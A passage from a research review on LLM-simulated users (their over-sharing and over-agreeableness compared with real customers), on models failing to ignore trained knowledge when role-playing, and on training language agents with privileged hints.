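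*Sotopia-RL* doesn't test whether the model can identify its partner's goals. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) directly trains a small model to infer the other side's hidden preferences and predict how the other side will respond to its next move. This training also improved the model's negotiation.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Separating the speakers doesn't make a simulated person realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants through simulation consistently use role-playing language models as the users. τ-bench, a common test, is similar. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes how a simulated customer in τ-bench receives instructions, such as to return an order. The agent must find out what it needs from the customer, follow the company's rules and make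 the right changes to a database.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the script experiment, compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 of these tasks with 31 simulated customers. All of them dealt with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with them.

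Simulated customers volunteer more information than real ones. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer often supplies a full name, email address, order number and date straight away. This problem is milder than the one with scripts because the customer knows only its own side, but the agent still has little need to ask questions. *TRACER* (2026) also found that simulated users volunteer information in customer-service conversations, while real users reveal facts bit by bit. When annotators explained why simulated users from the Gemini and Doubao families seemed non-human, they cited too much information in 78% to 87% of cases.

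Better prompts may not be enough to make a model behave like a person. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Simulated customers also agree too readily. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the start of a real conversation and asked it for the customer's next message, then had another model classify both the real message and the simulated one. Customers who never bought anything showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. They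 seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

These simulators never saw the sales agent's private information, so a model can be too agreeable without being omniscient. But writing both sides did make a difference in the bargaining task, where GPT-3.5 reached a deal far more often as a scriptwriter than as two agents.

Chen's main measure is how much more the simulator overstates interest among non-buyers than among buyers. Part of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because real customers know how interested they are and the simulator can only estimate it. Suppose that at some point in the conversation, half of the customers say "not now" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and later pay. A simulator that reproduces this 50/50 split exactly will still appear to overstate interest among the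 non-buyers and understate it among the buyers.

This may explain why telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut its average error to a fifth of its earlier size but hardly changed the difference between the groups. The instruction made the simulator less eager overall but gave it no information about which customers would leave. The average error before this change is therefore clearer evidence of excessive agreeableness than the difference between the groups.

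### Knowledge that a prompt can't remove

Two agents that run on the same model share everything it learned in training, even if their prompts are separate. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model simulating a person can set such knowledge aside. They asked versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 to play survey respondents and rate both obscure real items, such as psyllium husk, and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". The prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of the item.

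The two models tested with direct questions, 96 each, never claimed to know the real items. Yet across all five models, respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated real household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower than invented ones. But they rated real brands with a bad record 0.63 points higher than invented ones, so the ratings seem to reflect familiarity as well as facts.

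The invented names may not be perfect matches, and the study has no human comparison. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also trust it more than "Psyllyer humb". But the results show that a model's claim not to know something is poor evidence that the knowledge doesn't affect its answers.

### Hints that disappear after training

Developers also deliberately give language models privileged information during training, as hints that help them succeed at difficult tasks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduced π-Distill, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a hint taken from a stronger model's successful attempt, and the student learns from the teacher's successful attempts without seeing the hint. As in Messikommer and colleagues' method, training penalizes the teacher for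 acting in ways that the student would find hard to copy. Penaloza and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the student acts and the hinted version of the same model gives feedback on each word.

On τ-bench and a travel-planning test, π-Distill outperformed the usual method of training a model to copy a stronger one and then applying reinforcement learning, even when that method had access to the stronger model's reasoning. Both tests measure how well an agent completes tasks, not how well it understands another person. But τ-bench includes a simulated customer, and some hints contain details the agent would normally have to ask for. For example, a hint that lists the stronger model's actions in full might include looking up an account by the customer's email address. A student that copied this step too closely could try the lookup before asking for the address. Another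 kind of hint gives only the names of the actions, so the agent still has to get the details from the conversation.

Better scores don't show that the student learned what was in the hint. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and gave the teacher worked solutions as hints. The student's average score on four maths tests rose from 35.6 to 59.5, but it rose to 67.6 when the hint was the solution to a different problem. When the teacher reasoned at length before answering, removing the solution made almost no difference (60.3 without it, 59.4 with it).

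The size and even the direction of the effect varied with the model and the training data, and each condition had only one training run. Shrestha and Tessier tested only maths and science, so their results are not direct evidence about models of other people. But they show that an experiment with hints needs a control in which the hint is wrong.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, found a failure closer to the one in the mutual-friend task, though with images instead of people. The teacher saw an enlarged view of the part of a picture that contained the answer, while the student saw the whole picture. Students trained with four published methods answered "yes" to false claims about pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They had learned to answer as confidently as a teacher with a clear view. They also used their zoom tool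 on only 7% to 59% of questions, while the original model used it on every one.

Dai and colleagues address this by rewarding the student for zooming in on the right area, so that it learns to obtain the teacher's view for itself. In a conversation, the equivalent would be asking a question, but this is harder to reward because the other person may lie or refuse to answer.

Gong and colleagues tested hints in conversation with a method called TACT. A small student model talks to a copy of itself. For each of the student's lines, a larger model suggests a more concise version and one with a different strategy, and the partner replies once to each. TACT then scores the versions automatically and selects one that seems to advance the student's goal in few words. The larger model uses this version as a hint when it gives feedback on the student's original line.

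The hint is a line the student could have said itself, and it contains none of the partner's private information. The partner's goal still indirectly affects which hint is chosen, because the partner replied with that goal in mind. On 450 Sotopia conversations, TACT raised the student's goal score from 4.33 to 5.61, compared with 4.96 for feedback from a teacher without the selected hints.

These scores don't show whether the student got better at working out what its partner wanted or just learned to write more effective lines. Shrestha and Tessier's control could help separate the two. If the student improved just as much with hints selected for a partner with a different goal, the benefit would not depend on understanding its own partner.
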